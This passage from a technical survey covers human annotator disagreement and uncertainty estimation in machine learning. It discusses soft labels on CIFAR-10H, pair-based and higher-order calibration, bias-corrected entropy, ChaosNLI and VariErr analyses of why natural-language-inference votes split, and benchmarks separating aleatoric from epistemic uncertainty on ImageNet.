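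People agreed on most of the photographs. The mean entropy of the votes is 0.17, apparently in nats, which is about the entropy of a 96–4 split. Roughly 30% of the photographs account for most of the disagreement. Singh and colleagues wanted a subset spread evenly over all levels of disagreement, so they sorted the photographs into ten bins by entropy and took up to 200 from each. They got 1,103 photographs instead of 2,000, presumably because the bins with the most disagreement held fewer than 200 each.

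### What soft labels changed

In 2019, Peterson and colleagues trained eight image networks on CIFAR-10H, once with CIFAR-10's original single labels and once with soft labels. On the other 50,000 CIFAR-10 photographs, soft labels raised average accuracy from 83.5% to 84.5% and lowered the cross-entropy loss from 0.7 to 0.5. The gains were larger on unusual examples from another collection, such as zebras labeled as horses, where accuracy rose from 49.4% to 51.4% and the loss fell from 2.9 to 1.8. The loss improved more than the accuracy because the soft-label networks were much less confident when they were wrong.

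Any softening of the labels might have had this effect, so the researchers ran a second experiment. They took networks already trained on the 50,000 photographs, trained them further on different kinds of label, and compared their predictions with people's votes on held-out photographs. For VGG, one of the networks, the cross-entropy was 0.71 before the extra training and 0.54 after it when the labels were single. Giving every photograph in a class the same average label distribution lowered it to 0.42, and using each photograph's own votes lowered it to 0.34. Disagreement therefore depends on the particular photograph as well as on which classes look alike. Averaging the predictions of all eight original networks gave 0.41, so an ensemble trained on single labels did not make up for the missing votes.

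The robustness in the paper's title was more limited. Soft labels roughly halved the loss when the researchers altered pixels slightly to mislead the networks. But a stronger attack, which adjusts the pixels in many small steps, cut accuracy to 1% with soft labels and 0% with single labels.

In newer studies, training on soft labels again brings predictions closer to people's votes, but it doesn't always improve accuracy. Singh and colleagues trained small classifiers on the outputs of DINOv2, a newer pretrained image network. On their 1,103 photographs, soft labels reduced the KL divergence from the votes from 0.596 to 0.406. Accuracy was 78.5% with hard labels and 78.1% with soft ones, a difference within the noise. On ChaosNLI, a set of sentence pairs with 100 votes each, soft labels reduced the divergence from 0.367 to 0.319 and raised accuracy from 51.8% to 55.3%. The paper reports an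 average reduction in divergence of 32%, but its results give 32% only for the photographs, 13% for the sentence pairs and 16% for the politeness ratings.

Soft labels also bring a network's uncertainty closer to people's. In *Uncertainty Estimation by Human Perception versus Neural Models*, Mendes, Romano and Garlan (2025) measured the correlation between the entropy of a network's predictions and the entropy of human votes. With ordinary training, the correlation on CIFAR-10H was 0.22 for dropout and 0.21 for an ensemble, and the best of six methods reached 0.24.

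| Study | Data | Correlation, hard labels | Correlation, soft labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mendes and colleagues | CIFAR-10H | 0.22 | 0.34 |
| Gheibi and Ghazizadeh | CIFAR-10H | 0.29 | 0.39 |
| Singh and colleagues | CIFAR-10H, contested subset | 0.35 | 0.49 |
| Mendes and colleagues | ImageNet-16H (noisy photographs) | 0.34 | 0.47 |
| Singh and colleagues | ChaosNLI | 0.13 | 0.28 |

Soft labels improve the correlations in every row, but none reaches 0.5. The rows are not strictly comparable, because the studies used different networks and Gheibi and Ghazizadeh correlated ranks instead of entropies. All the studies used the total entropy of the prediction, which combines aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty.

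Gheibi and Ghazizadeh also tested whether the soft form of the label matters, or only the information in the votes. They trained a network from scratch on 8,000 of the photographs. Its cross-entropy with people's votes was 0.728 after training on majority labels, 0.510 with soft labels, and 0.505 when they drew one vote per photograph at random on each pass through the data. The random draws did as well as soft labels, which is consistent with the two methods having equal expected losses. When they shuffled the label distributions among the photographs, accuracy fell to 12%.

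With only a few votes per photograph, random draws did slightly better than soft labels. At five votes, the cross-entropy was 0.560 for random draws and 0.586 for soft labels. The noise from the draws may keep the network from fitting so few votes too exactly. But each comparison rests on only five runs, and none remains significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

### Two groups of X-rays

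Even with better probabilities, we cannot tell why a network is uncertain. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a network that predicts from X-ray scans whether a bone needs a cast. Suppose it predicts 50% for each of 1,000 scans. All of the scans may be ambiguous, so that half of all doctors would recommend a cast for each one. Or 500 may clearly show a bone that needs a cast and 500 a bone that does not, but the network has not learned to tell them apart.

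If each scan has one label, about 500 labels are "yes" in both cases. More scans with one label each do not help as long as the network cannot tell the scans apart. The network is also *calibrated* in both cases, meaning that half of the scans with a 50% prediction turn out to be positive. Ordinary calibration concerns only total uncertainty.

A second doctor's independent opinion on each scan distinguishes the two groups. These are the expected numbers of scans with each pair of answers:

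| Two opinions | Ambiguous scans | Clear-cut scans |
|---|---|---|
| yes, yes | 250 | 500 |
| yes, no | 250 | 0 |
| no, yes | 250 | 0 |
| no, no | 250 | 500 |

Only ambiguous scans produce mixed pairs. With 1,000 scans, the share of mixed pairs has a standard error of at most 1.6 percentage points, which is small enough to distinguish 50% from zero.

### What the rate of mixed pairs measures

The same count works when the scans are neither all ambiguous nor all clear-cut. Let p be the share of doctors who would say "yes" to a given scan. Two independent doctors answer "yes, no" with probability p(1 − p) and "no, yes" with the same probability, so they disagree with probability 2p(1 − p). Over a group of scans, the expected rate of mixed pairs is therefore

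r = E[2p(1 − p)]

where E is the average over the scans in the group. This holds however p varies from scan to scan.

The variance of a single yes/no answer is p(1 − p), which Sale and colleagues use as their measure of aleatoric uncertainty. Ahdritz and colleagues multiply it by four so that an even split scores 1. They call the result Brier entropy, after the Brier score for probability forecasts. On their scale, the group's average aleatoric uncertainty is 2r. With more than two labels, the probability that two annotators disagree is 1 − Σₖ p(k)².

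Pairs also give the epistemic part. Ciosek, Rafiee and colleagues (2026), in *The Minimax Rate of Perturbed Second-Order Calibration*, start from the law of total variance. If m is the average of p over the group, then

m(1 − m) = E[p(1 − p)] + Var(p)

The left side is the total uncertainty, which we can estimate from single labels. The first term on the right is r/2. Subtracting it from the total leaves the variance of p, which measures how much scans that the network treats alike actually differ.

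| Group | Mixed pairs (r) | Total | Aleatoric (r/2) | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.5 for all scans | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| p = 0 for half, 1 for half | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.25 |
| p = 0.2 for half, 0.8 for half | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.09 |

Pairs of votes do not determine a group's average entropy. The last group has an average entropy of 0.72 bits. A group in which 64% of the scans have p = 0.5, 18% have p = 0 and 18% have p = 1 has the same mean p and the same rate of mixed pairs, but its average entropy is 0.64 bits. A third vote per scan would not distinguish the two groups, but a fourth would, because the votes would split 2–2 on 15% of the scans in the first group and 24% in the second.

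The idea of using pairs comes from *Experts Don't Cheat* (Johnson et al., 2024). Johnson and colleagues train a model to predict two people's answers to the same question, and let it see one answer while it predicts the other. For an ambiguous scan, one doctor's answer doesn't help predict the next doctor's. In the clear-cut group, the first answer determines the second, and in the group with p = 0.2 or 0.8, a "yes" raises the probability of a second "yes" from 50% to 68%. The improvement from seeing the first answer therefore measures the model's epistemic uncertainty. They prove that the estimates are correct if the model is calibrated over pairs of answers. For yes/no questions, they can also construct confidence intervals for the true probabilities when the model is miscalibrated, provided that some paired answers are available to check it.

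Ciosek and colleagues use pairs of labels to check and correct the uncertainty estimates of existing models. Suppose an ensemble gives a group of items an average prediction of 0.5, with a variance of 0.01 across its members. Let p be the probability that an annotator says "yes" to a given item. If both annotators say "yes" for 34% of the items, the average of p² is 0.34. The actual variance of p is then 0.34 − 0.5² = 0.09, and the correction replaces the ensemble's 0.01 with this value.

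In practice, hardly any two items get exactly the same output, so items can't simply be grouped by output. Ciosek and colleagues add a little random noise to the outputs and fit polynomials to the votes. They prove that the error in the estimated miscalibration shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of pairs, and that no method can do much better. Their guarantee covers only the model with the added noise.

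### Higher-order calibration

Ahdritz and colleagues extend the argument from pairs to any number of votes. They call k independent labels for the same item a *k-snapshot*. They consider models that return a collection of possible label distributions for each item, as an ensemble or a set of posterior samples does. Such a model is *higher-order calibrated* if, among all items that receive the same collection, the true label distributions occur in the same proportions as in the collection. The collection should contain only (0.5, 0.5) for the ambiguous scans, and half (1, 0) and half (0, 1) for the clear-cut scans.

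Under this condition, the first term of the entropy decomposition, the average entropy of the predictions, equals the true aleatoric uncertainty averaged over the items with that prediction. The second term, the mutual information, equals the average KL divergence of those items' true label distributions from their mean. Both results hold because the predicted distributions and the items' true label distributions form identical collections, so any average over one equals the same average over the other. The proof requires no assumptions about the data or the network, while Bayesian guarantees usually require that the model can represent the true label probabilities, which is hard to verify.

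A model can give correct aleatoric estimates without being higher-order calibrated. For example, a network that confidently labels every clear photograph of a cat as a truck gives the correct aleatoric entropy for those photographs, which is zero. Ahdritz and colleagues show that a model is higher-order calibrated if its estimates are correct for every concave measure of uncertainty, including measures that treat some labels differently from others.

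The theorem describes averages over items with the same prediction, so it cannot be used to show that a particular photograph is ambiguous. A model that gives every item the same collection can satisfy the definition perfectly, but its epistemic term then includes all the variation in the dataset. The guarantee's usefulness therefore depends on how finely the model distinguishes items.

The votes must also be independent. If the second doctor sees the first doctor's answer and tends to agree with it, the two disagree less often and ambiguous scans look clear-cut. Votes may not be independent draws from one distribution even when annotators can't see each other's answers. Some questions, such as whether a patient recovered, allow only one label.

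We can't observe the true label distributions, so in practice we check the condition by comparing predicted and observed k-snapshots. Ahdritz and colleagues prove that a model that matches the snapshots exactly is within L/(2√k) of full higher-order calibration, where L is the number of labels and the largest possible distance is 2. Under this worst-case bound, guaranteeing a distance of at most 0.1 takes 100 votes per item with two labels and 2,500 with ten. For Brier entropy, two votes per item are enough, because it depends only on the averages of p and p².

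### The error on CIFAR-10H by number of votes

Ahdritz and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10H. They trained a network on 45,000 ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs with one label each, then sorted the CIFAR-10H photographs into 100 groups by the network's top class and its confidence in that class. They drew k votes for each photograph in one half of CIFAR-10H and used each group's collection of vote shares as the prediction for new photographs in that group. They then compared the average entropy in this collection with the average entropy of the full sets of about 50 votes for photographs in the other half.

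| Votes per photograph (k) | Error in aleatoric estimate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.501 |
| 2 | 0.307 |
| 5 | 0.158 |
| 10 | 0.088 |
| 50 | 0.026 |

An ensemble of eight networks trained on single labels had an error of 0.308, about the same as the two-vote method. The ensemble was slightly more accurate, at 93.2% against 91.2%. Extra votes improved the aleatoric estimate but didn't change the network, so its accuracy was the same for every k.

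The trend is more reliable than the sizes of the errors. Entropy computed from two votes is too low on average, so the two-vote error should not exceed the dataset's mean entropy, but the error is 0.307 and the reported mean is only 0.17. The two figures probably use different scales or weights. The last row also understates the error, because the reference values also come from about 50 votes and share most of the remaining bias.

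The photographs with the highest ratio of epistemic to aleatoric uncertainty showed objects that were closely cropped or seen from odd angles. People identified these objects easily, so a better network could too. The photographs with the highest aleatoric share were mostly blurred or ambiguous. A few, including one of a cat in someone's arms, looked clear but had divided the annotators.

With small k, a model can match the snapshots almost perfectly and still be far from the true probabilities. *ProbabilityBench* (2026) measures this on tasks where the exact probabilities are known. On a credit-risk task with two labels per case, the predicted snapshots were only 0.017 from the correct ones, but the predicted distribution of probabilities was 0.144 from the true one. Almost all of the 0.144 error arises because the "yes" share of two votes can only be 0, 0.5 or 1. Even perfectly predicted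 snapshots would be 0.145 from the true distribution. More labels per case would reduce this gap, but more cases with two labels each would not.

### Entropy measured from a few votes

The errors at small k arise largely because the entropy of a few votes is, on average, lower than the entropy of the pool. If the pool splits evenly between two labels on an item, the true entropy is 1 bit. Three votes are unanimous with probability 1/4, giving an entropy of 0, and otherwise split 2–1, giving 0.918 bits. The expected measured entropy is therefore 0.75 × 0.918 = 0.69 bits.

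| Votes on an evenly split item | Expected measured entropy (bits) |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.69 |
| 5 | 0.83 |
| 10 | 0.92 |
| 50 | 0.985 |

Averaging over thousands of items with three votes each does not remove this bias, because every evenly split item contributes 0.69 bits on average. The bias is approximately −(K − 1)/(2n ln 2) bits for n votes spread over K labels. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (Inoshita, 2026) points out that it can reach about 1 bit when three people choose among five to ten plausible labels. Underestimating the entropy makes a model's errors look avoidable, and overestimating it makes the model look as though it cannot improve.

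Miller–Madow, the oldest correction that Inoshita compares, adds back the missing (K − 1)/(2n ln 2). If K counts only the labels people used, the estimate for a 2–1 vote rises from 0.918 to 1.16 bits, above the two-label maximum of 1 bit, and the estimate for a 3–0 vote stays at zero. The average estimate for the evenly split item rises to 0.87 bits, which is still too low. The Bayesian NSB estimator, named after Nemenman, Shafee and Bialek, uses a mixture of priors that makes all entropy values about equally likely before anyone votes.

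Inoshita's main method, a form of empirical Bayes, learns the prior from the dataset. For example, if people split evenly on half of all items and agree unanimously on the other half, a 3–0 vote comes from an evenly split item with probability 0.2, so its estimated entropy is 0.2 bits instead of zero. A 2–1 vote can only come from an evenly split item and gets 1 bit. The estimates average 0.5 bits over the whole dataset, which matches the true average. The actual method fits a mixture of Dirichlet distributions, which can represent near-unanimous items, divided items and common confusions between labels.

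The result depends on whether the fitted prior is right, and three votes per item provide little evidence about that. Inoshita therefore reports a range, from the uncorrected entropy at the low end to the NSB estimate at the high end. For emotion labels with about three votes per comment, the estimated lowest error rate any classifier could achieve ranged from 26% to 39%.

Using the same votes to estimate this limit and to score a classifier causes a separate error. Suppose people split evenly between two answers on an item, and three of them vote. The majority answer matches 75% of those three votes on average, but no guess can match a new person's answer more than half the time. Inoshita avoids this error by dividing each item's annotators into two groups, one for estimating the limit and the other for scoring.

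If Brier entropy is an acceptable measure, the rate of mixed pairs estimates it without any of the entropy corrections. Three votes form three pairs, of which two are mixed in a 2–1 vote and none in a unanimous vote. The evenly split item gets a 2–1 vote with probability 0.75, so its expected rate is 0.75 × 2/3 = 0.5, which equals the true value of 2p(1 − p). The estimate is crude for a single item, since it can only be 0 or 0.67, but it becomes accurate when averaged over many items.

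## Sentence pairs: how much human disagreement is irreducible

With a hundred votes per item, the bias from measuring entropy on a few votes almost disappears. But the votes still don't show why people disagree, or whether anything could reduce the disagreement. Much of the work on both questions uses *natural language inference*, a task in which annotators read two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis. They answer "entailment" if the hypothesis follows from the premise, "contradiction" if the premise rules it out, and "neutral" otherwise.

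### A hundred answers per pair

ChaosNLI is the standard dataset for studying disagreement on this task. Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions*, took 3,113 sentence pairs from two older collections, SNLI (based on image captions) and MNLI (based on several kinds of text). They chose pairs on which only three of the five existing labels agreed, then collected 100 new labels for each.

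The new majority label differed from the old one on 25% of the SNLI pairs and 32% of the MNLI pairs. Because the researchers had picked contested pairs, these changes affect only 3.8% and 5.1% of the full development sets.

Chance alone could produce changes on this scale. Suppose a share p of the pool favors one of two labels. Five annotators split 3–2 for that label with probability 10p³(1 − p)², and 3–2 for the other label with probability 10p²(1 − p)³. A 3–2 vote therefore favors the first label with probability p. If the pool splits 70–30, 30% of 3–2 votes favor the label that most of the pool rejects.

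A few changes look too large to be due to chance in who was sampled. In one pair, the premise describes a woman sitting on a bench wearing headphones, and the hypothesis is that she is listening to music. The old vote was 3–2 for entailment, but 93 of the 100 new annotators answered "neutral". A pool that splits 93–7 would produce the old vote only about 0.3% of the time. The instructions may explain the change, because Nie and colleagues defined entailment as "definitely correct", and headphones make music likely but not certain. Other pairs stayed as divided as before. For example, the new annotators split 50–50 on whether a person gliding with a huge parachute is "falling to safety".

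The accuracy of the language models of 2020 fell from about 90% on the pairs with the most agreement to about 50% on those with the least. On the MNLI pairs, the KL divergence from people's votes was between 0.67 and 0.88 nats for all nine models tested, compared with 0.36 for a uniform guess and 0.04 for a second group of 100 annotators. DistilBERT, the least accurate model, had the lowest divergence, probably because it was less confident when it was wrong.

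Newer systems do better, but still not well. Singh and colleagues reached a divergence of 0.319 with soft labels, while a uniform guess scores about 0.45 over both parts of the dataset. Lail (2026), in *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, asked one of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models to predict how the annotators had voted, and summed the absolute differences between predicted and actual shares to measure its error. Two halves of the same 100 votes differ by 0.158 on this measure. The model's error was about three times as large, roughly the distance between a 70–30 and a 47–53 split, though its average stated confidence was above 90 out of 100. Lail also fitted a statistical model to the votes and found that each prediction was worth about as much as five human labels.

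### Scatter or separate opinions

If disagreement is random scatter around a correct answer, people's ratings should form a single peak. *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences* (Pavlick and Kwiatkowski, 2019) tested this on 500 sentence pairs from five datasets. Fifty people rated each pair on a sliding scale from "definitely not true" to "definitely true". Removing unreliable raters left 496 pairs with an average of 39 ratings each.

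They held out ten ratings for each pair and fitted two models to the rest, a single bell curve and a mixture that could use several. One curve was enough for most pairs. But for 20% of them, the mixture gave a second curve more than a fifth of the weight, and where the two models differed, the mixture usually predicted the held-out ratings better. For example, raters disagreed about whether "swatting" something has to be forceful, and averaging such ratings can give an answer that hardly anyone holds.

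The test rules out random scatter for these pairs, but not shared mistakes. If a third of the raters misread the same word, their ratings would also form a second peak that appears in the held-out data.

### Why a vote splits

In *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) use a model from psychology and survey research that distinguishes difficult items, lasting differences between annotators, and momentary lapses (from fatigue, for example) as sources of disagreement. Unclear instructions are another source, and each source has a different remedy.

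| Source of disagreement | Example | What could reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous wording | "There is a bird in a cage that can talk" (the bird or the cage?) | Clearer wording |
| Mistakes | An annotator overlooks the word "not" | A second look by the same person |
| Unclear instructions | Does entailment require certainty or only high probability? | A more exact definition |
| Stable differences between people | Some readers think "swat" implies force | Knowing who is answering |

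Annotators' mistakes alone can produce a lot of entropy. About one in ten items shown to ChaosNLI's annotators was a hidden check with a nearly unanimous answer, and the annotators got about 92% of these checks right. If the other 8% were slips, spread evenly over the two wrong labels, a pair with only one defensible answer would still show 0.48 bits of entropy, compared with an average of 0.80 bits for the SNLI pairs in ChaosNLI. The true effect of slips is probably smaller, because 100 pairs whose five original labels all matched averaged only 0.31 bits in a pilot.

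Inoshita tries to remove mistakes statistically. In this model, each annotator answers randomly at a personal error rate and otherwise answers from the item's true label distribution. The data can determine both the error rates and the distributions because each annotator labels many items and each item has several annotators. Inoshita allows only simple kinds of random answer because a more flexible error model could treat genuine ambiguity as error.

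Any such correction requires assuming how much disagreement is legitimate. In *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation*, Gruber, Alber and colleagues (2025) point out that people often justify this assumption circularly, taking disagreement as evidence that a task is subjective and then citing the subjectivity as a reason to accept the disagreement.

On some tasks, people disagree even though one answer is right. Linguists use the term *complement coercion* for phrases such as "began the book", where the reader has to supply the activity. *The Extraordinary Failure of Complement Coercion Crowdsourcing* (2020) finds that usually only one label is correct for inferences from such phrases, and attributes annotators' disagreement to the difficulty of imagining a different scenario.

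### Asking annotators to judge their own labels

One way to separate labeling errors from real disagreement is to go back to the annotators. In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) had four people label 500 of the MNLI pairs in ChaosNLI. The annotators could choose more than one label for a pair, and wrote a one-sentence explanation for each label. At least a month later, they judged whether each explanation made sense for its label. They saw all the explanations for a pair, including their own, without names. The researchers count a label as an error if everyone who gave it later rejected their own explanation.

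In one pair, the premise is that a newspaper's price for preprints "might be as low as 5 or 6 cents per piece", and the hypothesis is that preprints can cost as much as $5. Two annotators answered "neutral", one "entailment" and one "contradiction", so the entropy of the vote was 1.5 bits. In the second round, the annotators who had answered "entailment" and "contradiction" rejected their own explanations. Only "neutral" remained, so the entropy fell to zero without any change to the sentences.

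Across the 500 pairs, the second round reduced the number of labels from 878 to 749, counting each label once per pair, and 188 pairs had at least one error. Agreement rose from 0.35 to 0.50, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The average number of labels per pair fell only from 1.76 to 1.50, so much of the variation remained.

The procedure can misjudge labels in both directions. An annotator who reads three other explanations may give up a reasonable minority view, which then counts as an error. A misreading counts as legitimate if the annotator repeats it a month later. Annotators also judged each other's labels more strictly than their own. If the judgments of the other annotators had been used, 258 pairs would have contained an error instead of 188.

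Deleting rare answers is a poor substitute for this second round. Weber-Genzel and colleagues ranked the 878 labels by how few of ChaosNLI's 100 annotators had chosen them, and checked whether the errors came first. The average precision was 32.5%, compared with 14.7% for a random order and 46.5% for a ranking by the other annotators' judgments. GPT-4, which also saw the explanations, reached 31.3% in 2024. Ranking labels by the probability that a small network gave them during training reached 22.8%.

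*EVADE* (Zuo, Plank and Peng, 2025) extended the dataset by replacing the annotators with language models from the Llama and Qwen families, which wrote explanations and then scored them. The models produced explanations for nearly every label on every pair, far more than people had given. Discarding explanations with low scores brought the remaining labels closer to ChaosNLI's votes. Removing the errors detected by the models also improved training more than removing those detected by people. Using models makes error detection cheaper, but agreement with ChaosNLI doesn't prove that a label is correct, because those votes also contain mistakes.

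Chew and colleagues used the VariErr judgments to measure the sources of disagreement, and found that the apparent main source depended on how they defined an error. When they counted any departure from the consensus label as an error, the log-odds of an error varied more between sentence pairs (standard deviation 0.74) than between annotators (0.30). When they counted only labels that an annotator later rejected, the pattern reversed, with standard deviations of 0.05 for sentence pairs and 1.19 for annotators.

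Their third analysis covered all the judgments that annotators made of one another's explanations. The variance was 1.16 between judges, 0.94 between sentence pairs and 0.23 between particular combinations of author and judge. Chew and colleagues conclude that the task fits individual truths better than a single shared one. The evidence for this is fairly weak, because there were only four annotators, the sentence pairs mattered nearly as much as the judges, and a judge can be strict without reading the sentences differently. The combinations are the most direct sign of shared perspectives, but they account for only a tenth of the combined variance from these three sources. Chew and colleagues also note that two people may agree consistently because they use the same shortcut.

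### Who was asked

Stable differences between annotators change what counts as "irreducible". Suppose an annotator pool has two equal groups. On one sentence pair, the first group answers "entailment" 90% of the time and "neutral" 10% of the time, and the second group does the reverse. The pool as a whole splits 50–50, with an entropy of 1 bit, but the entropy within each group is only 0.47 bits. The other 0.53 bits come from not knowing which group the annotator belongs to.

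With X for the sentence pair, Y for the answer and A for the annotator's group, this is

H(Y|X) = H(Y|X,A) + I(Y;A|X)

The left side is the entropy of the answer when only the sentences are known. The first term on the right is the entropy that remains once the group is known as well, and the second is the mutual information between the answer and the group. How much the group matters depends on how far apart the groups are:

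| Group 1 | Group 2 | H(Y given X) | H(Y given X and A) | Due to who was asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–50 | 50–50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 60–40 | 40–60 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| 90–10 | 10–90 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 100–0 | 0–100 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

The formula is the entropy decomposition with groups of people in place of posterior samples, but the mutual information has a different meaning. More votes reduce disagreement between posterior samples but not between groups. With enough votes, a model given only the sentences would have an epistemic estimate close to zero. Its aleatoric uncertainty really is 1 bit, but adding the group as an input would reduce it to 0.47 bits.

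The same choice affects estimates of aleatoric uncertainty from pairs of votes. Two people drawn at random from the whole pool disagree on this item 50% of the time, but two from the same group disagree only 18% of the time.

A can also stand for the individual annotator. If every annotator would give the same answer when asked again, H(Y|X,A) is zero and all of the disagreement is between people. Checking this requires repeated answers from the same person because, as Lail points out, one label per annotator cannot separate disagreement between people from each person's own inconsistency. Lail counts both as aleatoric, which is reasonable for a model that has to predict the answer of a random annotator from the pool.

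Pavlick and Kwiatkowski found that raters disagreed more when they had more to read. The variance of the ratings was 0.34 when raters saw single words, 0.41 with full sentences and 0.56 with a whole paragraph. For a fixed set of answers, knowing more can never raise the average entropy. The finding does not contradict this, because people who read a paragraph are answering a different question from people who read two words. The extra text gave them more to interpret and may also have tired them. The advantage of the mixture over the single curve rose from 0.11 to 0.21 between words and sentences but only to 0.22 with paragraphs, so the last increase in variance may be noise.

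### One truth, one distribution or several perspectives

A model's training target depends on which of these sources of disagreement one wants to keep. The traditional view treats disagreement as noise around one correct label. This view suits the sentence pair about newspaper preprints, where the dissenting annotators withdrew their answers. It also suits the headphones pair if entailment requires certainty. It works badly for the parachute pair, where a 101st annotator's answer would determine which label counts as correct.

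*The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* (Plank, 2022) argues that this view neglects genuine variation, which can come from disagreement, subjectivity or several plausible answers. Plank calls this *human label variation* and argues that it affects data collection, training and evaluation. On Plank's view, the model should learn the whole label distribution. Singh and colleagues go further and say that when people legitimately disagree, the annotators' distribution is the correct target rather than a noisy estimate of one.

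The label distribution is easy to use because it requires only vote counts, not a record of who voted. But the counts include mistakes, and they depend on who took part. If 80% of the annotators in the two-group example came from the first group, the vote would be 74–26 instead of 50–50. This is a practical problem, since *Whose Gold?* (2026) reports large differences between annotator pools on individual items in AI evaluation.

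*Perspectivism* holds that a dataset should preserve annotators' different views, and many of its supporters model each annotator or group separately. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (2025), a competition on learning from disagreement, scored systems on how well they predicted both the label distribution and individual annotators' answers. Ignatev, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*, predicted individual answers by giving a language model examples in its prompt. Combining these predictions into soft labels also gave competitive results on predicting the label distribution. *Fine-Grained Perspectives* (2026) uses the VariErr data to generate explanations in the style of particular annotators.

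With separate predictions, someone who knows that the groups answer 90–10 and 10–90 can calculate the vote for any mixture of the two, which a single distribution does not allow. But each annotator has to label enough items to reveal a pattern, and the model still has to predict how a new person would answer. With only four annotators, as in VariErr, it is hard to tell a shared perspective from a personal habit.

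Gruber and colleagues argue that observed variation usually contains both legitimate differences and errors, so none of these views fits a whole dataset. A reasonable compromise is to remove any label rejected by the annotator who gave it, and to keep annotator identities so that others can decide later whether to combine the votes.

### Calibration when people disagree

The choice of target also determines whether a model's confidence counts as accurate. The usual measure, *expected calibration error*, groups predictions by the probability of the top label. It compares the average probability in each group with the share of correct answers, then averages the gaps, weighted by group size. An answer normally counts as correct if the top label matches the human majority.

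Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022), in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, show why measuring calibration against the majority label fails. A perfect model that reports exactly how people voted would give the top label a probability of 0.6 on a pair with a 60–40 vote. That label always matches the majority, so the model would be right on all such pairs and have a measured calibration error of 0.4. To remove the error, it would have to give the top label a probability of 1, which would hide the disagreement.

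On the SNLI part of ChaosNLI, this perfect model had a calibration error of 0.25 because the majority label received 75% of the votes on average. RoBERTa, a language model that Baan and colleagues trained on ordinary SNLI labels, had a lower error of 0.14, although it matched the majority label on only 74% of the pairs.

They then applied temperature scaling, a standard correction that divides all of a network's raw scores by one constant. RoBERTa's calibration error fell from 0.14 to 0.03, but its average distance from the actual votes, measured as half the sum of the absolute differences, fell only from 0.26 to 0.22. The correction made confident predictions less extreme, so fewer pairs had very large errors, but fewer had almost none.

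Majority labels are useful for calibration when someone wants to know how likely the model is to match the majority, but that probability differs from the share of people who would agree with the model. If one new annotator, chosen at random, decided whether each prediction was correct, the perfect model would pass the usual calibration check. So would a model that predicts 50% for every item in a mixture of ambiguous and clear-cut items, as in the X-ray example. Baan and colleagues therefore compare the prediction with the votes separately for each item.

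Their distance measure needs many votes per item, as ChaosNLI has. Suppose the pool splits 60–40 but each item has only one vote. The prediction (0.6, 0.4) is then 0.48 from the vote on average, while (1, 0) is 0.40 away, so the falsely certain prediction again scores better. Cross-entropy avoids this problem even with one vote per item, because it is a proper scoring rule.

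## ImageNet: whether the two estimates measure two things

The entropy decomposition is useful for decisions only if its two terms can differ on the same item. If both terms are high for a sharp photograph of an unfamiliar animal and for a photograph too dark to show anything, they can't be used to tell which photograph needs more labels and which needs to be retaken.

*Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024), the first large test of this, compared nineteen methods on CIFAR-10 and eighteen of them on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Twelve of the methods return a range of possible label distributions for each photograph, as dropout and ensembles do, so the entropy decomposition applies to them. The others return a single score.

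### Human labels for ImageNet

To check the aleatoric estimates, Mucsányi and colleagues needed photographs with several human labels. ImageNet's original labels, from 2012, give one class per photograph. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues, 2020) collected new annotations, now known as ImageNet-ReaL, for the validation photographs. The candidate labels came from image networks, and several people reviewed them. Mucsányi and colleagues turned the votes on each photograph into a label distribution and used its entropy as the true aleatoric uncertainty.

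This entropy can be high without any disagreement. If a photograph shows a keyboard on a desk and every annotator accepts both labels, the votes split evenly and the entropy is 1 bit. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, relabeled the validation set and found that 33.3% of the photographs have more than one correct label and 3.8% show nothing from any of the 1,000 classes. About 12% of the original labels were wrong.

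A network trained on one label per photograph can't predict whether a photograph of a keyboard on a desk will be labeled "keyboard" or "desk", so this uncertainty counts as aleatoric even though it comes from the one-label format. An estimate that matches ImageNet-ReaL may therefore be detecting photographs that contain several objects, as well as photographs whose labels people disagree about.

### Scoring the estimates

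Mucsányi and colleagues scored aleatoric estimates by their rank correlation with the entropy of the human labels. A rank correlation compares how two measures order the same photographs. It is 1 if the orders are identical and near 0 if they are unrelated.

True epistemic uncertainty can't be observed, so the experiment used the detection of unfamiliar input as a substitute. Half of the test photographs were clean, and half had artificial corruptions strong enough to lower the network's accuracy by 27%. The score is the probability that a randomly chosen corrupted photograph gets a higher uncertainty estimate than a randomly chosen clean one.

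*Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement* (de Jong, Sburlea and colleagues, 2026) points out a weakness in the substitute. A network may learn from its training data that blurred photographs are hard to label. A high aleatoric estimate for a blurred photograph would then be correct, and the corruption would have changed both kinds of uncertainty.

### Two terms with nearly the same ranking

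On ImageNet, the aleatoric and epistemic terms of the entropy decomposition had a rank correlation between 0.78 and 0.99 for each of the twelve methods. On CIFAR-10, the correlation was at least 0.93 for eleven of them. Corrupting the photographs, which should mainly raise the epistemic term, lowered the ImageNet correlations only slightly.

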